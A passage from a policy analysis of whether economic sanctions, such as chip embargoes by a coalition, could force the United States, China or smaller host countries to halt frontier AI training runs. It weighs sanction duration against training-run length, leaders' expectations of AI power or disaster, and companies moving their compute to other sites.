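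Just Security argues, by contrast, that countries with an indispensable place in the AI supply chain are the least likely to face coercion. This is probably true, since Washington would hesitate to ruin the only supplier of a machine it needs. Their position gives the Netherlands or Taiwan a good chance of resisting American demands, but forcing the United States to give up its most valued technology would be much harder.

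Past sanctions also suggest that such a coalition would need to be unusually united. Hufbauer and colleagues scored international cooperation with the sender from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). Among attempts to force major policy changes, a category that excludes military cases and regime change, successful sanctions averaged 2.5 and failed ones 1.8. Outsiders had helped the target in 10% of the successes and 35% of the failures. The sender's costs were also lower in the successes, whereas a chip embargo would be extremely costly for the suppliers. Cooperation may not have caused the successes, though, since allies may prefer to join sanctions that look likely to work.

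The European Union could take the less drastic step of making safe training a condition of selling AI services in Europe. It has this option because its economy is about 70% as large as that of the United States, and American AI companies want to sell there. A company could accept the condition without any change in US policy. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would similarly set conditions on public purchases, requiring agencies to buy services with stronger guarantees against foreign interference for their sensitive work. But Europe's dependence on American cloud services would limit how far it could push, and companies could withhold their newest models from Europe and keep training them elsewhere.

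China has already won a modest concession by threatening to withhold rare earths. The same threat would be very unlikely to make the United States stop frontier training unless China stopped too, because American leaders would see the demand as an attempt to overtake them.

China differs from the United States as a target mainly because it has already suffered much of the loss that a chip sanction would cause. Beijing itself is keeping out many of Nvidia's chips, so China could avoid little further loss by complying. A coalition would have to threaten something new, such as broad trade restrictions on an economy of $21.5 trillion, and accept heavy losses of its own. China's leaders could also shift their country's losses onto people with little influence over them. The result of the test would probably be the same as for the United States, with a higher e because China makes some of its own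 chips.

### Sanctions take years and training runs take months

*On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2023) analyses 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018. They lasted 4.75 years on average, and 70% lasted less than six years. Of the 362 that had ended by 2018, the study counts 76% as compliance by the target, including partial successes and negotiated settlements. The average duration includes sanctions that failed, so it doesn't measure only how long targets took to concede. It also includes some sanctions still in force in 2018, which would eventually last longer than the data show.

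It would take 100,000 H100s about 117 days to reach the cap in Aguirre's proposal. A developer could complete roughly 15 runs of that length, one after another, during an average sanction.

If a coalition discovers a four-month training run halfway through and imposes sanctions the same day, the host suffers only two months of losses before the run ends, or one-sixth of L if the losses are spread evenly over the year. The other ten months of losses can influence the host's decision only if it expects the coalition to keep punishing it for a run that nobody can undo. By then the developer has a trained model, whose files it can copy and hide.

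Some targets give in much faster than average. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from American banks. Chavez reports that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence, and went into liquidation. But a bank is in trouble within hours of losing access to dollars, while a data centre that can't get new chips can still finish the run it has started.

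The type of sanction also affects how quickly it works. Jeong (2019), in *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions*, found that cutting off foreign aid brings concessions faster than other sanctions do, and attributes this to the loss falling disproportionately on elites and the regime's key supporters. The advantage fades as governments adjust. A chip cut-off in Abu Dhabi would also hurt people close to the ruler, so it might work faster than a general trade embargo. But if it did not work early, G42 would have time to find other sites and suppliers.

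A sanction begun after a violation is therefore mostly useful against the next run, or against the release of the finished model. The threat of a sanction can prevent the first run only if the host believes beforehand that the penalty will follow. A coalition could make the threat more believable by agreeing in advance that chip shipments stop automatically when a host refuses inspectors, so that members do not have to negotiate while the run continues. It would also need to agree on how shipments resume. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* points out that several senders often cannot lift sanctions together because their aims differ. One member might therefore still refuse to supply a host that had complied.

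### Leaders who expect power or disaster from AI

The figures so far treat AI as an ordinary industry. A government that expects it to bring decisive military or economic power will value it much more highly. Suppose American leaders see a 1% chance that continuing for another year will give them an advantage they value at one year of US GDP, or $32.6 trillion. This adds $326 billion to B, raising it to about $406 billion. Even if they were certain to face a sanction, it would now have to cost the country about $1.2 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP.

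For comparison, the economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that UN sanctions reduce a target's annual growth by more than 2 percentage points. Most of those targets were far smaller and weaker than the United States. Leaders who expect to gain decisive power soon may also ignore losses in later years, because they think nobody will be able to enforce the sanction by then.

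This belief would affect a small host less. Malaysia's government would not own a model that a foreign tenant trained in Johor, and it could hardly expect the tenant to share any power the model brought. The UAE is in between, because G42 develops its own models but depends on American chips and partners.

Leaders may instead share the sender's fear. If the same American leaders also saw a 1.25% chance that the year's training would cause a disaster as bad as the advantage was good, the expected harm would cancel the $406 billion. They would then have reason to stop without any sanction, if stopping removed the danger.

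But the United States might not remove the risk by stopping alone. If rivals continued and three-quarters of the risk remained, the country would avoid only about $102 billion of expected harm while giving up $406 billion. Leaders who are afraid of AI may therefore continue because they fear a rival's AI more than their own. Sanctions would be useful to them mainly as a guarantee that others would also stop. They would care more about inspections of their rivals than about the size of the penalty, and with inspections in place, a fairly small penalty could be enough.

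### When the operator moves its work

Even a host that yields may not give the sender what it wants. Suppose a sanction has a 60% chance of making the host order a training run to stop, and the company then has a 50% chance of finding another site. The sanction has only a 30% chance of stopping the run. The sender bears the full cost of the sanction either way, and a host that orders the stop loses the business even if the training continues elsewhere.

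An operator can also weaken the host's position before the host gives any order, by threatening to take future investment elsewhere. This makes compliance more expensive for the host, which raises B. The threat is weaker when the host's neighbours are also under pressure.

The November rule will provide some evidence on this. The Business Times reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, expects it to shift investment towards countries and operators that face fewer regulatory obstacles. The five listed countries hold only 7 to 9% of the world's operational data centre capacity, so there are plenty of alternatives. Chinese companies already use some of them. Natixis estimates that Southeast Asia supplies about two-thirds of the computing power they rent abroad, so about a third comes from elsewhere.

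Some companies can move more easily than others. In the four Southeast Asian countries under the rule, only 16% of data centres are self-built, compared with 48% in the United States, according to The Business Times. The rest are colocation sites. Tenants there can leave when the lease ends, but they must get permission to take their controlled chips across a border and find another site with enough power to run them. A company that rents computing power over the internet can move much faster if another cloud provider has spare chips.

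A sender can limit this by attaching its conditions to the company or the chips instead of the country, as the November rule's worldwide control on renting does. Natixis therefore thinks the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland and may affect Chinese deals in Japan, although neither country is on the list of five. A coalition that sanctioned hosts one at a time would have to keep adding countries as companies moved. It would have the most trouble with companies that moved to the United States or China, which have the most computing power and are the hardest hosts to sanction.
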